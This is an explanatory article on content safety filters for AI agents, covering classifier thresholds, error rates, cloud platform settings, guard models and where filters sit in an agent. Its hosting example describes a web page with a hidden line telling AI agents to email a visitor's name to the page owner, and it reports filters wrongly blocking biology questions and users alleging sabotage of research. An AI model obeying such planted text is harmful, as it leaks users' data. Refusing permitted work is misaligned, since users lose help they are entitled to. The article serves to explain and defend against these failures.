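# Content safety filters on AI agents and their disclosure in model cards

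## Filters, refusals and model cards

A content safety filter is a set of classifiers and rules, separate from an AI model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block either. A classifier is an automated system that sorts content into categories or scores it, for example by how likely a message is to concern malware. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding.

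Companies put filters around agents as well as chatbots. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. In a simple chatbot exchange, a filter checks one question and one answer, but an agent collects text from many places, and if the filter wrongly flags any of it, the job can stop half-way.

Developers who publicly describe their filters often do so in a model card or a system card. A model card is published with a model and covers its uses, tests and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model.

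### The path of a request

A user might ask a research agent a harmless question, such as how asthma drugs work, and request a one-page explanation with recent sources.

The application combines the message with whatever else the model needs, such as standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and an input classifier scores the combined input. If the score reaches the provider's threshold, the filter flags the request, and the provider either withholds an answer or sends the request to a less capable model, a step called fallback. Otherwise, the request goes to the original model. An agent will probably write a tool call before it answers, here a search query. The application then runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.

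Both the model and the filter now have new material to process. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable generally available models, lists the user's message, web search results, files, memory and content from connected services as material the checks cover. A paragraph in a pharmacology article can therefore stop a task even when the user's instructions were harmless. The agent may repeat this cycle many times before it has a page to deliver.

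The output filter runs last. Some filters wait for the complete answer, and others check it while the model is still writing. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of both. A filter that needs the whole answer makes the user wait. One that checks each token (a word or a fragment of a word) as it appears can cut off harmful text early, but it has not seen the rest of the passage, so it may stop at the last word of "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. The user sees the answer only if it passes. Otherwise the application needs something else to show, and most popular chatbots use a canned apology, according to Google's guidance for developers.

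In June 2026 the technology site The Verge asked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 questions about asthma, hay fever, cell membranes and mitochondria. According to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Fable 5 answered none of them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 did not refuse for lack of knowledge, since Anthropic's scientists had compared molecular biology hypotheses from a less restricted version of the same model with those from Opus models, and preferred the former about 80% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, confirmed that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and announced a revised classifier that should let most everyday health questions through.

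A filter can stop an agent's task before the agent makes any tool calls. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to have Fable 5 orchestrate a rewrite of salmon, a program his laboratory uses to analyse RNA sequencing data, from C++ into Rust. He had already moved several other programs between the two languages, mostly with Opus models. He wrote a long brief with implementation and testing instructions, but the filter flagged it immediately, with an option to send it to Opus 4.8. Although the task was software engineering, the biological subject matter presumably triggered the filter. Fable 5 also had cybersecurity filters, however, and a user cannot always tell which words caused a flag.

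### Refusals, policies and account actions

When a user gets no answer, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the exchange. In a refusal, the model declines the request, as it learned to do in training. In a block, the filter withholds a request or an output, regardless of what the model would have done with it. The distinction matters most when fixing a mistake. If a model wrongly refuses questions about asthma, the developer has to change the model or its instructions, but if a filter wrongly blocks them, the developer can retrain the classifier and leave the model alone, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two as separate layers of defence. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and also runs classifiers during the conversation.

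The term "refusal" can mean either a filter's block or the model's own decision not to answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* shows that the API, the interface through which programmers' software sends requests to Claude, labels a classifier's block a "refusal". Wang and colleagues likewise use "over-refusal" for cases where a guard blocks safe text. Elsewhere, "over-refusal" means that the model itself turned down a benign prompt. A count of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it includes.

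A usage policy sets out what customers may do, but it doesn't block anything by itself. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 explains that the company added classifiers for the same purpose because the developers most willing to break the terms are the ones it least wants to speed up. A filter can also trigger on requests that the policy allows, such as questions about asthma drugs. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, a zone it calls a "safety margin", because a filter that stops only plainly dangerous requests will miss some that are well disguised.

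In an account action, the provider suspends or restricts a user's access instead of acting on a single request. The provider can base this decision on a much longer record than a filter has available when it runs. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, and it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Developers can also limit a model's skills during training, which is the hardest kind of restriction to recognise from the outside. In November 2026 some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. In response, Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus said that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but that with Fable 5.2 it "limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many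 Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). Kernels are the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip. A limit set in training produces no refusal or flag, so the user only gets a worse answer. Anthropic also filters some kernel development for non-standard chips, but in those cases the user should see a notice that the model has switched.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter produces a false positive when it flags content it should have allowed, and a false negative when it lets restricted content through. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 requests, of which 100 belong to a restricted category.

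| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of restricted requests that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

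The filter leaves 95% of harmless requests alone, yet roughly 85% of its flags are wrong. Harmless requests outnumber restricted ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of harmless requests it flags still outnumber the restricted requests it catches. If traffic were half restricted and half harmless, the same filter would flag 4,500 restricted requests and 250 harmless ones, for a precision of about 95%. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

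The flag rate, 5.85% in the table, is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly. Companies can measure it easily because nobody has to judge whether each flag was correct. Anthropic gave a flag rate when it said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Readers can't tell from that figure how many of the flags were mistakes.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. All of these measures except the flag rate also require someone to sort the requests into the two rows, and developers and users do not always agree on how to sort them.

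### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were meant to include numbers like these from the beginning. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) argued that people who wanted to use a trained model had no way of learning beforehand where it failed. The failures came to light only later, when they harmed users, as when the graduate student Joy Buolamwini discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including the model's intended use, the data behind it, its measured performance and its caveats.

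"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that a classifier's card state the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. It also recommends reporting several error rates, since different groups care about different errors. For example, people who run a surveillance system may want few false negatives, while the people being watched may want few false positives.

One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" documents the TOXICITY model of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. Filters use classifiers of this kind. The card warns against using the model for fully automated moderation. It also compares two versions of the model, the earlier of which performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Google's guidance explains that comments mentioning frequently attacked groups are more often abusive, so a classifier trained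 on an unbalanced collection of comments can learn to treat the groups' names as signs of abuse. The card's only performance measure does not depend on a threshold, so a website owner could not use it to work out how many harmless comments a given setting would remove.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Liang and colleagues analyzed a large number of model cards in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating such cards automatically.

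System cards cover the whole system people use, as well as the trained model. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. It covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to attacks on agents, tests by outside organizations and the model's possible welfare. It also explains which topics the new classifiers cover and what happens in each product after they flag something. The card has a changelog. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed how one of the filters behaved and rewrote the passages about it, which a card about a finished model would seldom require.

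### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on June 9, 2026, have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different filters. Fable 5 went to the general public with all the filters in place, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's developer documentation describes Mythos 5 as lacking the safety classifiers, but the launch announcement states more exactly that the company lifted the safeguards "in some areas". The security partners got a version without the cybersecurity filters, while a planned programme for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry filters and keep the cybersecurity ones.

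Providers that sell one model in two forms do so because much advanced work is dual-use, meaning that the same request can serve a defender or an attacker. A provider can remove a filter for vetted customers and keep it on for everyone else, whereas training a skill out of the weights removes it for all customers.

The two products differed widely on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With the filters off, Mythos 5 gained the ability to run any code in more than half of the cases. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

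Such a gap also complicates testing models on ordinary work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports results from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The article points out that a score taken without the filters belongs to a version the public cannot use. Anthropic's system card states whether the company ran each evaluation with or without the filters.

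The public product can also change while the underlying model stays the same. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked a reported way around the cybersecurity filter but produced more false positives in routine coding. In August, its new biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the November versions, again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for organisations that want Mythos.

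## Categories, scores and thresholds

The rule that turns a classifier's result into a decision to block is usually a threshold. Either the provider or the deployer (the organisation that builds a product or agent on the model) sets it.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide to the filters around Google's Gemini models, gives an example in which a programmer tells Gemini to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores the answer for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Three categories score close to zero, but harassment gets 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity, both of which Google Cloud rates "medium". The programmer has set every category to block anything rated low or higher, so the filter withholds the answer. If the programmer had blocked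 only "high" ratings, the filter would have let the same answer through.

### Probability and severity

A probability score estimates how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category, while a severity score estimates how harmful the text is. Google's *Safety settings* guide for the Gemini API compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would find the second more severe. A filter that uses only probability can therefore let through a severe text because the classifier gave it a low probability.

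Google's Gemini API blocks content based on its probability score alone. On Google Cloud, the default method blocks content when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold, but a deployer who adjusts the filter in the web console gets a version that ignores severity.

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, rates the severity of harmful content. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that offers models from many developers, instead rates how confident its classifier is that content is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A "high" rating on Azure might indicate a bomb threat, while Bedrock can give the same rating to a crude insult if its classifier is confident that the text is harmful.

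### Fixed categories with severity levels

Azure's filter has four categories of harm, which Microsoft calls hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. The classifier rates content as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and Microsoft publishes definitions and sample sentences for each level. In the violence examples, "You are the bomb!" is safe, and the opinion that physical punishment does children no harm is low. Advice on shooting a stranger without getting caught is medium, and a threat to blow up a hospital is high.

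These levels are broad. Medium violence includes both the advice on shooting a stranger and historical references to genocide and the Holocaust that do not endorse them. By these definitions, no threshold separates the two. Filtering medium content may remove parts of a history lesson, and filtering only high content lets the murder advice through. Microsoft's "safe" level does cover violent terms in educational and historical contexts, so some history lessons will pass, depending on how the classifier rates the passage.

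None of the four fixed categories covers malware or laboratory biology, the subjects of Fable 5's most contested filters. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Japanese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy and false-positive rates may vary in others.

### A score for each category

OpenAI offers a free classifier for text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a flag for each of 13 categories, and a score for each category. A deployer can use OpenAI's flags or set its own threshold for each score. A forum for crime writers, for example, could allow high violence scores but still act on low scores for sexual content involving minors.

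OpenAI splits some categories by severity instead of assigning severity levels, so "harassment" has a companion category called "harassment/threatening" and "violence" has one called "violence/graphic". The category can also depend on the target, so hateful content about a religious group counts as hate but hateful content about chess players counts as harassment.

OpenAI measures how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1. On OpenAI's test data the area was 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of this difference may come from the test data, since AUPRC tends to fall when a category is rare. Even so, a deployer who applied a single threshold to all 13 scores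 should expect very different error rates across categories.

Like the measure on the TOXICITY card, these figures do not show how many harmless messages OpenAI's built-in flags would catch. They are also fairly old, since OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024, although it dated the document June 2026.

OpenAI trained its classifiers on artificial sentences to make them less likely to treat the names of groups as signs of abuse. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful sentence when the subject was a demographic group and a harmless one when it was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

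### Guard models that read a policy

Azure's filter and OpenAI's moderation classifier both learned their categories in training. A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to act as a safety classifier. Some guard models take their rules as input each time they run.

Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a small model of this kind. It takes a written policy, the user's message and the assistant's answer as input, and labels the message and the answer separately as "harmful" or "unharmful". In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks how to shoplift and the assistant declines, so the correct labels are "harmful" for the message and "unharmful" for the answer. That example uses NVIDIA's default list of 22 categories, which includes violence and malware as well as vaguer entries such as "Needs Caution" and "Immoral/Unethical".

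A deployer can replace the list of categories with its own policy. Another of NVIDIA's examples uses a one-sentence policy against investment advice and stock recommendations. In it, the user asks whether to invest in Bitcoin, and the assistant recommends putting in half the portfolio. That answer fits none of Azure's four harm categories, but it plainly breaks the policy given to the guard model.

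Nemotron can write out its reasoning before the verdict, which helps with complicated or unusual policies, or it can skip the reasoning to save time. It doesn't return a score in either mode, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust. A deployer who finds the investment rule too strict has to reword it, perhaps to allow general explanations of how Bitcoin works, and then test the new wording.

OpenAI released two larger guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It made them by further training its open-weight (publicly downloadable) gpt-oss models to apply a policy supplied with each text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two guard models with the original gpt-oss models, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, and Safety Reasoner, a guard model that OpenAI uses internally.

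Two of the three tests report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of about 18%, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

| Model | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat | Accuracy, several policies at once |
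|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

ToxicChat is a public benchmark built from users' messages to an open-source chatbot. The extra training raised the gpt-oss models' scores by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on both F1 tests. The guard models beat Safety Reasoner by only a tenth of a point on the 2022 set, a difference OpenAI says is not statistically significant, and scored slightly below both Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat. The larger guard model did no better than the smaller one on either F1 test.

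The last column shows results on a harder task. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's verdict was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner, the best of the six models, got about half the texts right.

OpenAI does not give precision and recall separately, so a deployer cannot tell which kind of mistake these models make more often. An F1 of 80% could come from a filter with 80% recall and 80% precision, or from one that catches nearly everything it should but is wrong about a third of the time when it flags something.

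OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so training one may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says that reasoning about a policy takes time and computing power, which makes the model hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

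### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a deployer has 1,000 outputs from an agent, and reviewers have labelled 100 of them harmful. The deployer runs a classifier on all 1,000 and tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 70% | 1% | 89% |

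At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 135 outputs, 90 of them correctly. At 0.8, it flags 79, 70 of them correctly. Raising the threshold therefore avoids flagging 36 harmless outputs but lets 20 more harmful ones through. The F1 scores are about 77% and 78%, too close to give much reason to choose one threshold over the other.

The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false positive counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed harmful output counts as *m* units, the total is 45 + 10*m* at the lower threshold and 9 + 30*m* at the higher one. The totals are equal when *m* is 1.8, and the lower threshold is better when *m* is larger. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the total is 145 units at the lower threshold and 309 at the higher one, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, the totals are 55 and 39.

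The break-even point also depends on how common harmful content is. Suppose that only 100 in 10,000 outputs in live traffic are harmful and the error rates stay the same. The lower threshold then flags 495 harmless outputs and the higher one flags 99. Raising the threshold still lets 20 more harmful outputs through but avoids flagging 396 harmless ones, so the lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false positive. A deployer who chose 0.5 from the test set, assuming a miss was five times as bad, would have chosen the wrong threshold for live traffic.

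The harm from filtering errors differs between products, so a homework helper for children has good reason to accept more false positives than a tool for novelists. A false positive also does less harm if another model answers the user than if the whole task stops.

Harm is hardest to estimate for rare disasters. A successful biological attack would do enormous harm, but most of the requests that a biology filter misses would never lead to one. The average harm per miss is therefore a huge number multiplied by a tiny and uncertain probability, and two careful people could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's "safety margin" reflects a judgement that this average is high.

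A score of 0.8 can safely be read as an 80% chance that the text is harmful only if someone has compared the classifier's scores with labelled examples and found that about 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 were harmful. The match can fail on a different kind of text from those examples.

### What deployers can change

Many deployers never see a raw score, because cloud platforms offer a few named settings instead. The table compares the settings for OpenAI's models on Azure, for Google's Gemini API and for Amazon Bedrock.

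| | Azure OpenAI models | Gemini API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later | No guardrail until a customer sets one up |
| Open to all customers | Low, medium or high threshold | Off, or one of three thresholds | No filter, or one of three strengths |
| Needs approval | Turning filters off, or labelling without blocking | No adjustable setting | No guardrail setting |
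| Customers cannot switch off | The four harm filters, unless Microsoft approves | Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children | Detection of abuse and of child sexual abuse images |

Azure is the strictest of the three by default. Microsoft applies the medium threshold to prompts and answers for text, vision, image-generation and audio models. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) and checks text models' answers for known copyrighted text and code.

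Any customer can move the four thresholds, separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older version of Azure's AI portal, says customers need approval to turn the harm filters off or to use "annotate only", a mode in which the filter reports its verdict but blocks nothing. Only "managed customers" could apply, and the guide says it was not possible to become one at the time. Microsoft's newer documentation still reserves the "off" setting for approved customers.

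In the newer portal, Microsoft lets deployers override the four harm controls on inputs and outputs but not delete them. Deployers cannot edit Microsoft's default guardrail (the platform's name for a set of filter settings), so they have to create a new one to use different settings. An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's. A guardrail assigned to the agent completely replaces the model's, even if the agent's is looser. "Annotate only" is not available for agents, so deployers cannot use it to see what an agent's filter would flag before letting it block anything.

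The names of the settings are easy to misread. Azure's "low" threshold flags low, medium and high severity, which makes it the strictest of the three. "Configure content filters" describes this correctly, but two of Microsoft's newer pages label "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. The newer configuration guide also advises deployers to start restrictively, "with higher severity thresholds", which would give them the loosest filter. On Bedrock, a "high" filter strength is the strictest, since it blocks everything the classifier rates as harmful with low confidence or more. A team that copied its settings by name from one platform to the other would get roughly the opposite of what it intended.

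Azure's approval rule has exceptions. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a simple switch that disables filtering on an individual endpoint, for models deployed from the catalogue through what Azure calls serverless endpoints. Azure also completes requests without filtering when the filtering system is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and puts an error message in the response data. Deployers whose software doesn't check for that message won't know that the answer was unfiltered.

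Google, by contrast, leaves all of the Gemini API's adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google's reason is the model's "inherent safety", presumably meaning that training already makes Gemini decline most harmful requests. A deployer who keeps the defaults is therefore relying mainly on refusals, plus the built-in protections that nobody can adjust.

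On Google Cloud, the adjustable filters are also off by default for recent models, although the sample request in its documentation still gives "block medium and above" as the default. The "off" setting returns no scores. A separate setting, BLOCK_NONE, returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google Cloud restricts who can use it. As on Azure, customers face more restrictions if they want to see the filter's results without blocking than if they let it block. Customers can't switch off the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

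Google Cloud does not update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, and makes any changes in a later model. A deployer who has measured the false positives for one version of Gemini can expect the measurement to hold while that version is in use, at least on similar traffic. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in the first three months, so its users could not expect the same.

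Bedrock leaves the most to the customer. A guardrail acts on a request only if the deployer has created it and named it in the call, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, or if an administrator has imposed it. It can check for six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. Deployers can also block exact words or describe forbidden topics in their own words, such as illegal investment advice for a banking assistant. The filters do not check the model's written reasoning.

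According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, every guardrail needs at least one filter and a message to show when it blocks something. The AWS console's standard settings are medium for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from Turbot, which sells cloud management software. Deployers can choose different strengths for prompts and responses. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* also describes a "Detect (no action)" option, which reports harmful content without blocking it. AWS does not require special approval for this option, although Microsoft does for its equivalent.

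An agent's builder may not have the final say over its guardrails, however. In April 2026 AWS began letting an organisation's administrators enforce a guardrail on every model call across the organisation's accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If the administrator and the builder both set a control, the stricter one applies (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026). This is safer than Azure's rule for agents, under which a loose agent guardrail replaces a strict one on the model, but a builder who sees too many false positives may have to ask an administrator to fix them.

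AWS also runs checks that customers do not configure. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images and may block the request and report it to the authorities. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. Some large customers are exempt from this storage until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

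Requests can therefore still fail after a deployer switches off every adjustable filter. The AWS blog post *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes such failures to the model's training, the developer's usage policy and the platform's own protections. It is written for public-sector customers, such as police analysts who have to read threatening messages, and advises them to check first whether the developer permits their kind of work. It then recommends trying several models on samples of their own material, because they can't tell from published benchmarks which one will do the job.

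## Where a filter sits in an agent

Even with fixed categories and a fixed threshold, a classifier can allow or block the same task depending on which text it receives and when. Suppose an employee of a web-hosting company asks an agent to open a page that a visitor reported, summarise it and email a report to the company's abuse team. The page urges readers to attack a mosque and explains how to build a bomb. It also contains a line, invisible to human readers, that tells AI agents to email the visitor's name to the page's owner. Ideally, a filter would let the agent finish the report but would block the email to the owner.

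### The user's message

A filter on the user's message runs before the model starts work. In the hosting example it has nothing to flag, because the employee asked only for a summary and a report, and the agent hasn't opened the page yet. If the employee had pasted the page into the message, the filter would have received the bomb instructions and probably blocked the task, even though its purpose was the same.

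"Input" can also mean everything the model receives, as it does for Fable 5's filters. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a scheme for placing checks around agents, the "input" check covers only the user's message, and a separate check before each call to the model covers the full context.

Microsoft estimates that filtering at each position adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds on Foundry, its platform for building agents. An application can hide this delay by running the filter and the agent at the same time. *Guardrails and human review*, from the documentation for OpenAI's Agents SDK (a software kit for building agents), recommends this when speed matters more than wasted work, and recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent would be costly or risky. With a parallel check, the agent may already have used a tool by the time the check finishes.

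### The finished answer

A filter on the finished answer can catch harmful text wherever it came from, including a web page. But an agent that reports threats to an abuse team has to describe them and may have to quote them. A filter that checks only the report can flag a quotation as a threat.

NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, a guide to the company's toolkit for adding checks to AI applications, gives an example of how a filter's position affects what the user sees. A user asks for NVIDIA's stock price on behalf of a client, John Smith. The application tells the model always to use the client's ID in its answers, and a database lookup returns the ID "BOMB ME". With a filter on the user's message only, the answer includes the ID and a price of $180. With a second filter on the answer, the user typically gets "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

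In the example, the output filter blocks a harmless answer to a harmless question, though NVIDIA presents the block as the safe result. The filter receives only the answer and a policy that forbids harmful content, so its input doesn't show that the alarming words are a database entry.

A filter that checks only the finished answer makes the user wait. At 100 tokens a second, a 600-token report takes six seconds to write, and the user sees none of it until the filter has run. The filter also runs too late to stop any emails the agent sent while working.

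### The exchange as a whole

An exchange filter reads the request and the answer together. In the hosting example, the employee's request gives the filter reason to treat the threats as quotations. But if the report copies the bomb instructions in full, they are as usable as they were on the original page, so a filter could reasonably block that report and allow one that only mentions the instructions.

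NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* places the guard model both before and after the main model. The guard model first checks the user's message with the answer left blank, then checks the message and answer together. In the sample run, the first check blocks a question about shoplifting, so the user gets only a canned apology. The main model never gets to answer, though it might well have declined safely.

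Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that the main cause of wrongful blocks is filtering on the question alone. Such a filter has to block any question that could lead to a harmful answer, although many models already respond to dangerous questions with a refusal or a warning. They therefore sort exchanges into four groups: harmless questions, and harmful questions that lead to a refusal, a warning or a harmful answer. Only the last group needs blocking.

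Li and Zhan's filter, OutGuard, is a set of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained one probe for each layer of a model that accepts images and text, using labels that five other models had given to its answers. The probes that did well on held-out data vote on whether an answer is harmful. On the main test with the model LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocked 7.5% of acceptable ones.

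A comparison in the same study suggests that much of the improvement comes from the labels. An existing filter called LoD wrongly blocked 62.5% of acceptable cases on LLaVA. After Li and Zhan retrained its classifier on their labels, which describe the answer, that figure fell to 11.2%, but LoD's misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5%.

OutGuard did much worse on XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its over-refusal rate there was 58% on LLaVA and 63% on Qwen 3.5. The competing filters did even worse on LLaVA, with rates between 71% and 100%. OutGuard also needs access to the model's activations, which a deployer using a closed model through an API does not have.

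Wang and colleagues studied the same question with filters that read text. They gave one small guard model only the prompt, and then the prompt with GPT-4o's full answer. With the answer included, wrongful refusals on harmless but sensitive requests fell from 26.2% to 17.1%, and successful jailbreaks fell from 55.7% to 30.3%. Including the answer reduced wrongful refusals in three of their four comparisons. In the fourth, where a different guard model protected DeepSeek-R1, they rose from 10.6% to 12.9%.

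Anthropic uses an exchange classifier in its Constitutional Classifiers++ system. Like any filter that checks a model's answer, an exchange classifier must either wait for the full answer or judge only part of it.

### Text still being streamed

Most chat products stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. A filter can check each piece before the user sees it, or the application can show the text immediately and remove it if the filter flags it.

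At 100 tokens a second, a model takes half a second to write 50 tokens. If the filter checks every 50 tokens and the application holds the text back, the first words of each piece arrive half a second late, plus the time the check takes. If the application shows the text at once, the user can read up to 50 unchecked tokens, plus whatever the model writes during the check. For *N* tokens between checks, a writing speed of *r* tokens a second and a check lasting *c* seconds, the two costs are:

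Longest delay = *N* ÷ *r* + *c*

Most unchecked text = *N* + *r* × *c*

If a check takes 0.1 seconds, the delay is 0.6 seconds or the exposure is 60 tokens. The model keeps writing while the filter works, so the delay does not add up over a long answer as long as the filter keeps pace.

Checking less often saves computing power and gives the filter more text to judge at once, but it means a longer delay or more text released before it is checked. By default, NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit checks text in pieces of 200 tokens, which means either a two-second delay or 200 tokens released before the check, not counting the time the check takes. It also carries 50 tokens over from one piece to the next so that the filter doesn't miss a phrase split between them.

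#### Holding text back or retracting it

Providers' defaults differ in how much text is checked before the user sees it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode for OpenAI models on Azure that holds text back and releases it in pieces after checking each one. Amazon Bedrock also holds text back by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. OpenAI's library of checks has the most cautious default. According to its guide *Streaming vs Blocking*, the user sees nothing until every check on the whole answer has finished. NVIDIA's toolkit shows text before checking it unless the deployer changes the setting.

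Azure customers can choose an asynchronous filter instead, which shows every token immediately. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens of English, or two and a half seconds of output at 100 tokens a second. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives them a word at a time until a late copyright warning ends the stream.

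Microsoft advises applications in this mode to remove flagged text they have already displayed, but a user may have read or copied it by then. Material flagged late may also fall outside Microsoft's promise to protect customers from copyright claims. If the text went to another program, such as an email tool, it may be too late to retract it.

Some systems do not check streamed text at all. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI applications, skips its output checks when an answer is streamed, because the checks need the complete text. In its documentation, the company recommends turning streaming off for steps whose output is passed to a tool. Few agents need streaming at those steps, because no one is reading the output as it is generated.

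#### Two unsafe verdicts in a row

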